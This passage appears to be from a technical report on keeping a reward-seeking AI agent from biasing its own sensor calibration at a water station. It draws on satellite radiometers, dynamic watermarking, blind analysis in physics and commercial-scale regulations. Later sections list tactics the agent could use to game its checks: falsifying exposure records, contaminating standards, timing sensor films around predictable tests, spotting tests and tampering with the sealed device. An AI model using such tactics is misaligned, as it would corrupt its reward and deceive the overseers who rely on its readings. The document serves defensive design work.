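### What the drift model can still get wrong

Leaving out noise, the agent's estimate of the pollution is its reading minus the offset it expects, so its reward is

10 − y + E[b | h]

Every extra 1 mg/L that the agent attributes to drift still adds 1 to its reward. The agent can't gain by writing a false number into memory, but it gains if its drift model overestimates drift. Suppose the modeled fouling rate is 0.2 mg/L a year instead of 0.1. After 30 years, the agent estimates an offset of 6 mg/L and a pollution level of 1 mg/L. It believes the water is clean, and its reward is 9 when it should be 6.

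Everitt and Hutter avoid this problem in their own design by assuming that the reward an agent observes is correct unless the agent deliberately interferes with its sensors. They consider accidental errors of this kind unlikely, but such errors are routine for underwater sensors.

Hibbard has the agent adopt the model that best combines a good fit to its history with a short description. At the station, this rule doesn't determine whether the sensor is drifting or pollution is getting worse, because a steady change in either would explain the rising readings equally simply.

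Hibbard shows that an agent that judges changes by its present goals won't rewrite those goals. But he argues that it can't judge a new prediction model by predicting its consequences, because it would have to use the old model to do so. It has to choose the model that best explains what has already happened. Judging models by past data is an important safeguard for calibration, because an agent that chose its drift model by expected reward would choose the one with the most drift.

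Everitt and colleagues find that the two kinds of agent differ in the same way as they do with stored offsets. A correction-aware agent may try to preserve its current model, which at the station could mean keeping the figure of 0.2 mg/L a year for decades. A correction-ignoring agent has no reason to influence later models, provided its model is private and its reward function stays fixed.

Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail badly in much simpler ways than wireheading. His example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while drying his hair. A wrong drift model is harder to notice, because it can still predict every reading correctly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recommends that agents keep updating their models as their history grows, but 30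 more years of readings from the same sensor would not correct this error. A single test in water known to contain 4 mg/L would reveal it, because the sensor would read 7 where the faulty model predicts 10.

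## External references and protected reference sensors

A bottle of water containing exactly 4 mg/L of pollution would settle what 30 years of readings cannot, provided that nothing has changed its contents and the agent didn't fill it. More generally, a reference is useful against tampering if it passes three tests:

- designers know its value from something other than the sensor it checks;
- the value stays constant or changes in a way they can predict;
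- the agent can neither alter the reference nor choose among several versions of it.

Engineers have always cared about the first two. The third matters when the machine doing the calibration gains from the result.

| Reference | Independent value? | Stable? | Out of the agent's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural constant or fixed point | Yes | Yes, but the apparatus around it ages | The constant is, the apparatus is not |
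| Moon or star | Yes, given a good model of its brightness | Mostly | Yes, except for the choice of when to look |
| Carried standard, such as a lamp or a solution | Yes, at the start | No, but often predictably | No |
| Duplicate sensor | No, it shows only changes since the start | Fairly, if rarely exposed | No |
| Neighbouring instrument | Only if someone calibrates it separately | It has its own drift | Yes, if someone else runs it |

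The references are listed roughly from best to worst, though a neighbouring sensor can rank anywhere. A reference satellite with its own operators would rank near the top, and another sensor of the same make in the same water would rank last.

Natural constants make the best references because nobody has to preserve them. *Development of a Quantum Blackbody Thermometer toward Primary On-orbit Thermometry* (2026) describes work toward a satellite thermometer that would derive temperature from physical law, without comparison to another thermometer. At the water-treatment station, the closest equivalent is pure water, which by definition contains no pollution. A small still could make it on site. After 30 years the sensor would read 3 mg/L in pure water, and that reading is its offset.

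A reference also has to pass through the whole instrument. *On-Orbit Degradation of Solar Instruments* (BenMoussa, Gissot and colleagues, 2013) describes an ultraviolet telescope on SOHO, a solar observatory launched in 1995. About every two weeks, a lamp lit the telescope's detector with visible light. The lamp images showed most of the detector's loss of sensitivity, but not the 20 per cent or so caused by a thin film of contaminant, probably water, which absorbed ultraviolet light and let visible light through. At the station, a test voltage fed into the sensor's electronics would likewise fail to reveal the algae on its tip.

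### Solar radiometers and their twins

Satellites have measured the power of sunlight above the atmosphere since 1978. It is about 1,361 watts per square metre (W/m²) and varies by around 0.1 per cent over the 11-year solar cycle. Kopp (2025), in *Solar irradiance measurements*, says climate research needs measurements that are stable to 0.001 per cent a year, so these instruments have to track their own ageing very closely.

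A typical radiometer lets sunlight into a black cavity through a shutter. An electric heater holds the cavity at a constant temperature, so the heater needs less power when the shutter opens, and the difference gives the power of the sunlight absorbed. The instrument can measure electrical power to about one part in a million. But ultraviolet light gradually bleaches the black coating, so the cavity absorbs less sunlight. The heater can't be used to detect this, because its heat doesn't pass through the coating.

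Designers therefore add a second cavity that stays shut nearly all the time. DIARAD, one of the radiometers on SOHO, has two channels for this reason. BenMoussa and colleagues report that, by the time of their study, the working channel had been exposed to sunlight for about 8.5 years and the other for about three days. By 2012 their readings differed by around 1.2 W/m².

Kolar, Šikonja and Treven (2020), in *Iterative Correction of Sensor Degradation and a Bayesian Multi-Sensor Data Fusion Method*, write the two signals as

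a = s · d(eₐ) and b = s · d(e_b)

where s is the true sunlight, eₐ and e_b are the exposures of the working detector and the twin, and d is the wear curve, the fraction of the original sensitivity that remains after a given exposure. An unexposed detector has d(0) = 1. The sunlight cancels from the ratio:

a / b = d(eₐ) / d(e_b)

If the twin were perfectly fresh, this ratio would be the wear of the working detector. Since the twin has aged a little too, Kolar and colleagues proceed in steps:

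1. They treat the twin as fresh and plot the ratio against the working detector's exposure, which gives a first wear curve.
2. They use that curve to correct the twin for its own exposure.
3. They recompute the ratio with the corrected twin and repeat until the curve stops changing.

To see why this works, suppose the twin always has half the exposure of the working detector. Repeating the steps multiplies the ratios at exposures e, e/2, e/4 and so on:

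d(e)/d(e/2) × d(e/2)/d(e/4) × d(e/4)/d(e/8) × …

Everything cancels except d(e) in the numerator and, in the denominator, the wear at a vanishingly small exposure, which is 1. Kolar and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true signal if there is no noise, both detectors follow the same wear curve, both start unworn and the twin is always less exposed. They couldn't extend the proof to noisy signals, although the method worked on simulated ones.

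In *The total solar irradiance during the recent solar minimum period*, Finsterle, Montillet and colleagues (2021) applied the method to the SOHO radiometers and compared the result with an independent satellite's record. Between the solar minima of 2008–09 and 2019–20, the two records diverged by 0.28 W/m², or 0.02 per cent in 11 years. This is about twice the drift acceptable for climate research.

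### A twin for the station

Fouling at the station adds to the reading instead of scaling it, so the agent needs the difference between two sensors in the same water. If f(e) is the offset after e years of immersion, then

main reading − twin reading = f(eₐ) − f(e_b)

and the pollution cancels. The main sensor has been in the water for 30 years and has an offset of 3 mg/L. The twin waits in a dry, sealed chamber between comparisons, and how much it ages depends on how often the agent uses it.

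| Twin's time in the water | Total over 30 years | Twin's own offset (mg/L) | Difference between the sensors (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes a week | 5.4 days | 0.0015 | 2.9985 |
| 1 hour a month | 15 days | 0.004 | 2.996 |
| 1 hour a day | 1.25 years | 0.125 | 2.875 |
| Half the time | 15 years | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With one hour a month, the agent could ignore the twin's wear and store 2.996, an error of 0.004 mg/L. Correcting the twin as Kolar and colleagues do would remove that error. Each comparison also measures the whole offset again, so noise doesn't accumulate.

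### Ageing that a twin does not reveal

These figures assume that only immersion ages a sensor. Space instruments give reason to doubt this. SOHO's second radiometer, PMO6, lost about 0.3 parts per million of its sensitivity per day regardless of exposure. Researchers noticed only because they compared PMO6's twin with the twin of DIARAD, which has a different design and a different black paint. The loss comes to 0.011 per cent a year, ten times the tolerable drift. BenMoussa and colleagues wrote that such corrections were still debated and that nobody had yet reproduced them on the ground.

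A closed cover doesn't stop radiation. The ultraviolet detectors of SOVA, an instrument that a space shuttle brought back to Earth in 1993, lost about 70 per cent of their signal, apparently regardless of how long their covers had been open. Brief exposure to the sun can also do a lot of damage. On the French satellite Picard, the backup ultraviolet channels of one instrument had lost an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of their signal after only 40 hours in the sun.

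An agent can follow the procedure honestly and still store the wrong value. Suppose that 0.01 mg/L of the station sensor's 0.1 mg/L annual drift comes from a component that ages just as fast in the dry chamber. After 30 years, this component makes both sensors read 0.3 mg/L too high, and the shared error cancels when the agent subtracts one reading from the other. The agent stores 2.7 mg/L instead of 3, estimates the pollution at 4.3 mg/L and receives 5.7 a day. If the component lowered both readings by the same amount instead, and fouling added 0.11 mg/L a year, the agent would store 3.3 mg/L and receive 6.3 a day.

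Comparing a sensor with its twin also doesn't reveal errors present from the start. According to Kopp, the two DIARAD channels disagree by 3.76 W/m² for reasons nobody found, and the two PMO6 channels disagree by 4.41 W/m². Comparing the channels in each pair can show how much the working channel has changed, but not which channel was right to begin with.

The two sensors must also be alike. LYRA, a radiometer on a small European satellite, has three units with different combinations of filters and detectors. After 375 hours in the sun, one unit had lost 58 per cent of its signal in the first channel and 29 per cent in the third, while another had lost 28 per cent in the first and 45 per cent in the third.

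In the last two weeks of the Picard mission, the operators directly tested the assumption that the two radiometers degrade alike by making the backup the main one. Ball, Schmutz and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the beginning to end-of-mission sensitivity change of the PREcision MOnitor Sensor*, confirmed that the backup lost sensitivity in much the same way as the original main radiometer had. The test uses up the backup, so a station that has to keep running would need another one.

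Instruments commonly carry more than one spare. The Total Irradiance Monitor on NASA's SORCE satellite had four cavities, and *Science Highlights and Final Updates from 17 Years of Total Solar Irradiance* gives the duty cycles of the three backups as 1, 0.5 and 0.25 per cent. An ultraviolet instrument on NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory has three filters. The second faces the Sun for about five minutes a day to check the first, and the third for five minutes a week to check the second. About once a year, a rocket carries up a separate instrument to check the result.

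SORCE also shows what can happen without a third channel. Its spectral instrument had two channels and lost up to 40 per cent of its sensitivity in the ultraviolet. The instrument's long-term record contains trends that contradict the solar cycle and one another, and Kopp considers them very likely false. Its successor has a third channel and better protection from contamination, and the trends it records mostly follow the cycle.

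The station should carry at least two identical sensors, to measure wear from use, and one that works on a different principle, to detect ageing that the identical sensors share. The best protection is a main sensor that hardly drifts, because a smaller correction leaves less room for error, accidental or deliberate. SORCE's irradiance monitor, which has a metal coating instead of black paint, lost only 0.025 per cent in 17 years, while PMO6 lost about 0.4 per cent.

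### Diffusers, the Moon and the air

Many satellites that photograph the Earth calibrate on a panel called a solar diffuser, as MODIS does, because the Sun is far too bright for them to view directly. Sunlight darkens the panel, most strongly at the shortest wavelengths, so MODIS has a monitor that compares the panel with a dimmed view of the Sun. The Ozone Monitoring Instrument on NASA's Aura satellite carries three diffusers and uses them at different rates, as with the twin radiometers.

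The Moon can serve as a calibration reference without protection because its surface hardly changes in a human lifetime. Its brightness depends on its phase, distance and viewing angle, so calibration requires a detailed model. The two satellites that carry MODIS roll about once a month to view the Moon at nearly the same phase, which limits the effect of errors in the model.

Stars and quiet parts of the Sun can also serve as references, but using them requires assuming that they are constant. Researchers used that assumption to check a spectrometer on SOHO and concluded that it had lost half its sensitivity at all wavelengths in 13 years. An earlier correction had put the loss mainly at the wavelengths of the brightest spectral lines. A comparison with a calibrated instrument on a rocket supported the newer result.

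Some ocean floats can read their oxygen sensor in the air when they surface, about every ten days, which gives them an excellent reference. Dry air is 20.95 per cent oxygen everywhere. If the air pressure is 1,013 hectopascals and water vapour contributes 20 of them, oxygen contributes 0.2095 × 993, or 208 hectopascals. If the sensor shows 200, its readings need to be multiplied by 1.04. The float can't change the atmosphere, and analysts on shore can get the air pressure from weather data.

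Salinity has no such check. Analysts compare a float's readings from deep water, where salinity changes slowly, with measurements that ships have made nearby. But they have to decide which ship data count as nearby, and if the deep water really has become saltier, their correction may erase the change.

### Neighbouring instruments and reference satellites

Agreement between neighbouring sensors is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Around 2000, several solar radiometers agreed on a total solar irradiance near 1,366 W/m². SORCE's 2003 reading of 1,361 was the outlier, and laboratory tests took years to establish that it was right. The older designs admitted two to three times as much light as they were meant to measure, and some of the excess scattered into the cavity. Several of those instruments also relied on a ground standard that was 0.34 per cent too high. Kopp remarks that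 the episode shows how wanting to agree with others can affect science.

Neighbouring sensors that disagree create a different problem. The solar radiometer ACRIM-2 launched too late to overlap with its predecessor, leaving a gap of about three years that two other instruments covered. *ACRIM total solar irradiance satellite composite validation versus TSI proxy models* (2014) reports that one instrument's readings rose by 0.27 W/m² a year and the other's fell by the same amount. Over three years the readings would diverge by 1.6 W/m², more than the Sun varies over a whole cycle, so the choice of instrument determines the long-term trend. The ACRIM team linked its records using the rising instrument's data as published. A rival team first altered those data, arguing that the instrument had no twin to track its wear, and found a different trend. Kopp notes that newer statistical analyses support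 the alterations.

Nobody on either team was rewarded for reporting a brighter or dimmer Sun, but Kopp finds that compilers of such records tended to prefer their own instruments where they could. The later consensus record weights every available instrument by a statistical rule, so its compilers don't choose which ones to favor.

An agent that calibrates against several neighbours could influence its own result through the weights it gives them. Stanković and colleagues prove that when some sensors in a network keep fixed calibrations, the others converge to a weighted average of those calibrations. If two fixed sensors implied offsets of 2.8 and 3.2, the agent could move its own offset anywhere between them by changing their weights. To prevent this, designers would have to set the weights in advance.

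A satellite built as a reference avoids much of this. *NuAncestor* (2025) proposes one for telescopes that measure tiny shifts in the colour of starlight. It would carry a laser frequency comb, a light source with precisely known frequencies, and act as an artificial star. Observatories would book calibration slots, and the satellite would point its beam at each telescope at the agreed time, lighting a patch of ground about 100 metres wide.

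The satellite's motion shifts the frequencies that arrive on the ground. The designers are considering whether the satellite should compensate before it transmits, or transmit unchanged light and supply the shifted frequencies for the telescope's operators to use afterwards. For a self-calibrating agent, compensating before transmission would be safer because it leaves the agent no calculation to adjust. The agent should not be able to pick its slots either.

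A good outside reference becomes more valuable with time. Kopp considers a solar trend of 0.001 per cent a year. Instruments that might drift by 0.001 per cent a year can barely detect it, however long they run. But after 40 years the Sun has changed by 0.04 per cent, and two measurements accurate to 0.01 per cent, one at the start and one at the end, are enough to detect the change. The station could likewise keep a standard sealed until year 30 and use it to correct all the accumulated error at once, as long as the contents hadn't changed.

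### What a reward-seeking agent could still influence

The agent could easily falsify the twin's exposure record. Kolar and colleagues rely on the expert who makes the correction to supply the exposures, and at the station that would be the agent. Suppose the twin has spent one hour a month in the water, but the agent records that it was there half the time. The software then calculates that the twin has fouled half as much as the main sensor, so the true offset is twice the difference between them. It stores an offset of about 6 mg/L instead of 3, and the reward rises from 6 to 9 without the agent falsifying any readings. Recording exposures with a counter driven by the chamber door, which the agent can read but not write to, prevents this.

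The agent can also actually leave the twin exposed to the water. It has no reason to do this while fouling raises the readings, because a dirty twin would make the measured offset smaller. But suppose fouling lowered the readings by 0.1 mg/L a year. After 30 years the main sensor would read 1, and so would a twin left in the water all that time. The comparison would show no drift, and the agent would receive a reward of 9 a day instead of 6. A mechanical timer that limits how long the door can stay open prevents this and also protects the twin from accidents.

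If the sensors take turns, a change in pollution between readings makes the offset wrong. Suppose the pollution falls by 0.2 mg/L an hour every evening. The agent reads the main sensor at 7.2, waits an hour and reads the clean twin at 4.0, which gives an offset of 3.2 when the true offset is 3.0. DIARAD's two channels can't measure at the same time, so its team reads the working channel before and after each reading of the twin and interpolates. If the agent did the same at the station, its second main reading would be 6.8, the average 7.0 and the offset 3.0. Reading both sensors at once in the same water would be better still.

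An agent could also bias a comparison by choosing the conditions for it. The radiometers on SOHO warmed by several degrees over the mission, which shifted the PMO6 readings slightly until Finsterle and colleagues changed the temperature correction. If the reading from the station's main sensor rose by 0.02 mg/L relative to its twin's for every degree of warming, an agent that compared them at 25 °C instead of 15 °C would find an offset 0.2 mg/L higher. Designers can require comparisons at several set temperatures and check those temperatures with a thermometer the agent can't control.

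The most direct method is to contaminate the standard. If 1 mg/L of pollution leaks into the still's pure water, the sensor reads 4 in it, and the agent stores 4 and gains 1 a day. Sealing the still helps, but seals can fail. Using references made of different materials helps more, because one contaminant seldom affects them equally. On the Solar Dynamics Observatory, an aluminium-based filter degraded badly while a zirconium-based one a few millimetres away hardly changed. To tamper with two such references undetected, an agent would have to contaminate each by the right amount.

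Between comparisons, or after a twin fails, the agent depends on a drift curve, just as it does when its reference solution runs out. After DIARAD's twin stopped working in 2017, Finsterle and colleagues extended its wear curve with a cubic polynomial. Suppose the station's twins fail after comparisons that gave offsets of 0.98 mg/L in year 10 and 2.02 in year 20. The best straight line from zero predicts 3.01 in year 30, and a quadratic from zero through both points predicts 3.12. Errors of 0.02 in the comparisons therefore let the agent gain 0.11 a day by choosing the quadratic. Designers can remove that choice by fixing the type of curve before the station starts work. Finsterle and colleagues require that sensitivity never rise with exposure, which rules out many convenient shapes, but PMO6's sensitivity did rise during its first five days of exposure, and they had to correct those days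 by hand.

A fixed schedule stops the agent from picking a favourable moment, but it also lets the agent predict the next comparison. Just before the first of the month, the agent could coat the main sensor with a film that raises its reading from 7 to 8. The twin reads 4, so the software stores an offset of 4. The agent then wipes off the film, which returns the reading to 7, and receives 7 a day until the next comparison. If the agent couldn't predict the comparisons, it would have to leave the film on, and an offset of 4 would then be correct.

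## Test signals and hidden offsets the planner does not know

Designers can test an agent's sensor at random times, using signals whose sizes are stored only in a sealed device, so that the agent cannot prepare the sensor for each comparison. They can also withhold the information that the agent's calibration process would need to identify which corrections would raise reward. Both methods depend on hiding information from the planner, the part of the agent that chooses actions to raise reward.

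### Dynamic watermarking

Control engineers developed secret test signals to catch hacked sensors. In 2010 the Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant spin until they broke apart. Before each attack it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, which it then replayed in a loop to the control room. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) analyses a defence in which a trusted part of the system adds a small random signal to the inputs and checks that the sensor reports contain it in the right proportion. An old recording would fail this check because it would not contain the signal.

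Their simplest model has one input and one output:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + m·u(t) + w(t+1)

Here x is the true state, a is the fraction of it that carries over to the next step, u is the input, m is the effect of the input, and w is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance σ_w². A trusted actuator, the device that applies the input, uses

u(t) = p(t) + e(t)

where p(t) is the command from the normal control policy and e(t) is a new random number with variance σₑ². Anyone may know the distribution of e, but only the actuator knows its values. The sensor reports z(t), which equals x(t) if the report is honest.

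Without e, a hacked sensor could escape detection completely. Its hacker can calculate every command from the policy and the false reports, simulate a plant with invented disturbances, and report the simulation. With e, the actuator can run two tests:

1. The long-run average of [z(t+1) − a·z(t) − m·p(t) − m·e(t)]² must be σ_w².
2. The long-run average of [z(t+1) − a·z(t) − m·p(t)]² must be m²σₑ² + σ_w².

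Let v be the difference between the bracketed quantity in test 1 and the true disturbance w. If the sensor always reports the true state, v is always zero. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if a sensor passes both tests, the long-run average of v² is zero. If the system is also stable (a between −1 and 1), the long-run average squared difference between the reported and true states is also zero.

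The proof relies on the hacker seeing only the sum m·e + w, which means it can't cancel the disturbance w without also cancelling some of e. Any distortion must partly cancel w to pass test 1, and must also be uncorrelated with e to pass both tests. For example, suppose m is 1 and e and w each have a variance of 1. The best guess of w is then half the sum. If the hacker subtracts this guess and adds invented noise with a variance of 1, the average in test 1 rises from 1 to 1.5, and the average in test 2 falls from 2 to 1.5.

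The theorem assumes that the actuator is honest, that the engineers know a, m and σ_w², and that messages arrive unaltered. It also describes an infinite run, and an average of zero still allows false reports if they become rare enough. For practical use, Satchidanandan and Kumar suggest testing recent windows of data, because a sensor might send true reports for years before sending false ones.

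The secret signal also disturbs the system it protects. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) treats this as a trade-off, in which designers choose the signal with the best chance of detection within a limit on lost performance. *DynaMark* (2025) adjusts the signal's strength during operation in controllers for industrial machine tools.

The method has also worked on real cars. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses it to help a roadside unit match each car it can see to a network address. Each car adds small random changes to its steering or speed and sends the unit a record of them, and the unit looks for the car whose movements match. This worked on a laboratory track and in a field trial with two sedans and a traffic radar. The trials show that a sensor can pick up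 such a signal in practice, but they do not show that the signal defeats a cheat, because Ko and colleagues assume that every car is honest.

### Known doses at the station

The station's agent controls the treatment chemicals, so it can't serve as the trusted actuator. Designers would need a separate sealed device that adds a tracer, a harmless substance that the sensor registers as pollution, to a small chamber of water around the sensor. Suppose the sensor has gain g and offset b. A dose of d changes the reading by

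[g(x + d) + b] − [gx + b] = gd

The pollution and the offset cancel, so the change in the reading depends only on the gain and the dose. If 2 mg/L of tracer raises the reading by 1.8, the gain is 0.9. EPA's *Performance Specification 18* (2020), a US standard for monitors that measure hydrogen chloride in exhaust gas, already allows this kind of test. Operators can check calibration drift by adding known amounts of hydrogen chloride to the sampled gas.

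If each reading has a random error of 0.05 mg/L, the rise measured from a single 2 mg/L dose has an error of 0.07 mg/L, or 3.5 per cent of the dose. Averaging 16 doses reduces this to 0.9 per cent.

Random test times force the agent to keep its calibration accurate all the time. If the device has a one in seven chance of running a test each day, a false calibration that lasts 30 days has a (6/7)³⁰, or about 1 per cent, chance of going undetected. One that lasts a single day goes undetected 86 per cent of the time, but it inflates the agent's reward for only that day.

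The device has to leave its test readings out of the reward. Otherwise each dose would lower the agent's reward, and the agent would have a reason to block the injector.

### Why a dose does not reveal an offset

Because the offset cancels, the agent can store any offset and still pass. The table shows a sensor with a gain of 1 and an offset of 3 after 30 years. It reads 7 in the station's water, 9 after a dose of 2 mg/L, and 3 in a blank (a sample known to contain no pollution).

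| Stored values | Estimate in station water | Estimate after the dose | Rise | Estimate in a blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset 3, gain 1 (correct) | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Offset 5, gain 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Offset 7, gain 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Offset 3, gain 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The station needs both the dose, which exposes only the false gain, and the blank, which exposes only the false offsets. Chemists have the same problem. The Analytical Methods Committee's *Standard additions* (2009) warns that adding known amounts to a sample corrects errors in the slope of a calibration line, but that chemists must remove a constant background separately.

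The device must check the estimate before the software applies its floor at zero. After that, offsets of 3, 5 and 7 would all give a blank estimate of 0, and the two false ones would pass the check. A blank of pure water can also miss part of the error. If dissolved salts in the station's water add 0.5 to every reading, the blank still shows an offset of 3 when the total is 3.5.

The theorem for dynamic watermarking covers every kind of distortion, including a constant one, but it detects a constant offset through knowledge of how the plant behaves, not through the secret signal. If a sensor reports x + k, where k is constant, then v = k(1 − a), which isn't zero in a stable system. Suppose a is 0.9 and the sensor reads 3 mg/L too high. Its reports then look like those of an accurate sensor in a plant that receives an extra 0.3 mg/L of pollution at every step. The model rules out this extra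 pollution by assuming that disturbances average zero, but the station's agent doesn't know how much pollution flows in.

A slow change in the plant causes the same confusion. If *a* falls from 0.90 to 0.88 while the pollution stays at 4 mg/L, an accurate sensor fails the test by as much as one that reads 0.8 mg/L too low.

### How physicists hide their results from themselves

Doses and blanks reveal a false calibration after the agent has stored it. Blind analysis, a method from physics, instead withholds the information someone would need to favour one result over another.

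Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* traces the concern about experimenter bias to Frank Dunnington, who measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass in 1932. Dunnington warned that an experimenter can unconsciously "seek for those corrections and refinements which shift the results in the desired direction". To prevent this, he had his machinist build the apparatus with an angle close to 340 degrees and didn't learn the exact angle, which he needed to calculate the result, until he had finished the analysis.

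Klein and Roodman also describe four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s that agreed with one another but were about 17 kilometres per second too low. One explanation is that experimenters looked for errors until their result came close to the accepted value, and then stopped. Klein and Roodman caution that shared techniques could also produce this pattern.

The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, is a well-documented modern case. It measured how fast the spin of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, turns in a magnetic field. An earlier experiment's result had differed from theory by 2.4 parts per million, a possible sign of unknown particles. The analysts had to correct for effects such as changes in detector gain, and each correction could change the result.

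*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experiment hid the answer from its analysts. The clock that timed the detectors ran at a secret frequency between 39.997 and 39.999 megahertz instead of 40. The analysts' results were therefore wrong by an unknown 25 to 75 ppm, at least ten times the discrepancy with theory. The experiment used a second clock, with its own secret setting, to check that the first was stable. Five teams also worked with separate secret offsets in their software, and switched to a common offset only after completing and reviewing their analyses.

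According to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022), only two people knew the clock's true frequency, and neither was a member of the collaboration. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) reports that the clock sat in a locked crate, which independent Fermilab scientists checked every week. Even the smallest possible clock shift was about 200 times larger than the final measurement's uncertainty of 0.127 ppm.

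### Hiding which direction pays

A hidden offset alone wouldn't work at the station. It works for physicists because they may be drawn to a particular value, such as an earlier result, and they can't steer towards it without knowing their current result. The agent gets more reward from a higher stored offset, whatever the present value is. If software added a secret constant to the stored offset, raising the offset by 0.1 would still raise the reward by 0.1.

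KTeV, an experiment on particles called kaons, used a method that suits the station better. Its software showed the analysts

hidden result = ±1 × true result + C

with both the sign and the constant C chosen at random. Because of the random sign, the analysts couldn't tell whether a correction had moved the true result up or down.

At the station, sealed software could do this for the calibrator, the part of the agent that decides on corrections. Instead of the measured offset b, the calibrator would see

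h = s·b + C

where s is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It would decide which comparisons to discard and how to average the rest, and then commit to a value of h. The software would convert that value back into a stored offset, c = s(h − C).

Suppose b is 3, C is −5, and the calibrator keeps the highest of five noisy runs, which adds 0.058 to h on average. If s is +1, the calibrator sees numbers around −2 and the stored offset averages 3.058. If s is −1, it sees numbers around −8 and the stored offset averages 2.942. The two errors cancel on average, so the agent gains nothing from the bias, though the calibration is still less accurate than a plain average of the runs.

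However, the sign is hard to hide. *The Physics of the B Factories* (2014) warns that other figures and tables can reveal a blinded result. In BABAR, an experiment on particles called B mesons, analysts also had to scramble a plot they needed for checking their work, because the effect was visible in it. At the station, a calibrator given the fact that air bubbles always lower a reading could work out the sign from the direction of the outliers.

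The software must also draw a new sign and constant for each calibration. Otherwise the agent could add 0.1 to h, see whether its reward rises, and use the result in later calibrations. But with new values each time, the calibrator can't model drift, because it can't compare this year's offset with last year's. KTeV had a similar difficulty and removed the random sign early so that its analysts could fully assess their errors. At the station, the sealed software would have to fit the drift curve itself.

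Klein and Roodman say blind analysis removes only unintended bias, not deliberate bias or faults in the instrument. It would therefore help against habits an agent picked up in training, but an agent trying to cheat could look for the hidden offset.

### Keeping the secret for 30 years

Physicists can keep a secret offset from the people analyzing the data by giving it to someone else. In *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025), the experimenters leave an encrypted offset with someone outside the collaboration, and neither the person who wrote the blinding program nor the person who holds the password may do the analysis. The station lacks this separation because the secret, the key and the agent are all on one machine.

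A list of future test dates and the seed of a program that generates them would be the easiest secrets to steal. The sealed device can avoid storing either by making each decision just before it acts, using physical noise such as that in a resistor. An agent that broke into the device's memory would then find only past tests. However, randomness would not stop the agent from learning to falsify the device's verdicts.

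The planner may also recognise a test from its effects. Suppose natural variation in the pollution makes two successive readings differ by about 0.7 mg/L. A tracer dose of 2 mg/L then stands out, while one of 0.5 mg/L is hard to notice but also hard to measure. Estimating the gain to within 5 per cent takes about 50 of the larger doses or 800 of the smaller ones, which is four times as much tracer in total.

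A blank is even more obvious, because the reading drops from 7 to 3. An agent that noticed the drop could restore the correct offset until the test was over. To prevent this, the device can copy the stored offset before it lets the blank in, then check that copy. It should also lock the sensor's cleaning mechanism during the test so that the agent can't alter the sensor. With these safeguards, it doesn't matter if the agent recognises every test as soon as it begins, as long as it can't predict one.

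Supplies also limit testing. One test a week for 30 years is about 1,565 tests. With a one-litre chamber, the tracer for 2 mg/L doses would weigh only about 3 grams, but the blanks would require 1,565 litres of pure water or a still that works for the full 30 years. If the agent knows the size of the stock and counts the tests, it can work out when the tests must end.

The tracer may deteriorate long before it runs out. If it loses 1 per cent of its strength each year, a nominal dose of 2 mg/L contains only 1.48 mg/L after 30 years. The device would then calculate the sensor's gain as 0.74 and correct for a loss that never happened, raising the estimated pollution from 4 to 5.4 mg/L. An honest agent would fail the test, and if it accepted the device's correction, its reward would fall from 6 to 4.6 a day.

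## Limits on corrections: rules for commercial scales and emissions monitors

Because a sealed test device can lose accuracy over 30 years, designers may also want to limit how far any correction can move the stored offset. Regulators have long experience with such limits, since many businesses maintain the instruments that determine their income. A grocer who sells by weight earns more if the scale reads high. A power plant that pays for its pollution saves money if its monitor reads low, and the station's agent has the same incentive to make its sensor read low.

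The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the US rules for commercial scales in Handbook 44, *Specifications, Tolerances, and Other Technical Requirements for Weighing and Measuring Devices* (Chavez Baucom, Benham and colleagues, eds., 2025). The handbook grew out of similar ones that began in 1918, and many state and local authorities now adopt it.

### What a scale may adjust by itself

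Dust and rain slowly change what an empty scale shows. Many scales therefore have zero tracking, which automatically resets small readings to zero. Handbook 44 limits how much weight a scale may cancel in this way, in divisions, the smallest steps the display shows. NIST's *Automatic Weighing Systems* (2025) sets the limit at one division for most machines that weigh packages without an operator. For ordinary scales made since 2007, NCWM (2026), the council that votes on the handbook's contents, sets it at half a division, or three divisions for scales that weigh vehicles or railway wagons.

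The limit applies to weight added or removed all at once, so small steps can still add up. Suppose a dealer who buys scrap copper has a scale with 5-gram divisions, which is allowed to cancel up to 2.5 grams at a time. The dealer sprinkles 2 grams of sand on the empty platform, waits for the scale to return to zero, and repeats this 500 times. If the dealer then brushes off the sand while loading a customer's copper, the scale reads a kilogram too low.

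The handbook also lets a scale calibrate itself. NIST's *General Code* (2026), the part that covers all devices, requires the calibration mechanism to be inside the device. Once an official has sealed the device, neither the mechanism nor the calibration process may "facilitate fraud". The fraud rule sets a goal without a method for meeting it, but two maintenance rules in the same code are more specific.

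Under one rule, anyone who adjusts a scale must bring its error as close to zero as practicable. Even if a grocer's scale is allowed an error of 5 grams either way, the grocer may not set it 4 grams high. Under the other, a business is not maintaining its equipment properly if its instruments predominantly err in its favour. This rule applies regardless of the size of the errors, so it covers a shop with ten scales that all read slightly high.

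The station needs similar rules. If its designers adopted the USGS limit of 0.3 mg/L as a tolerance, the agent could keep its stored offset 0.29 mg/L too high for 30 years without violating it. A rule that every correction must aim for zero error would forbid this, but enforcing it requires knowing the error. Scale inspectors use test weights to measure the error. The station would need a protected reference sensor for this, and its designers could also add statistical tests for a run of corrections that favour the agent.

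### Seals, counters and loggers

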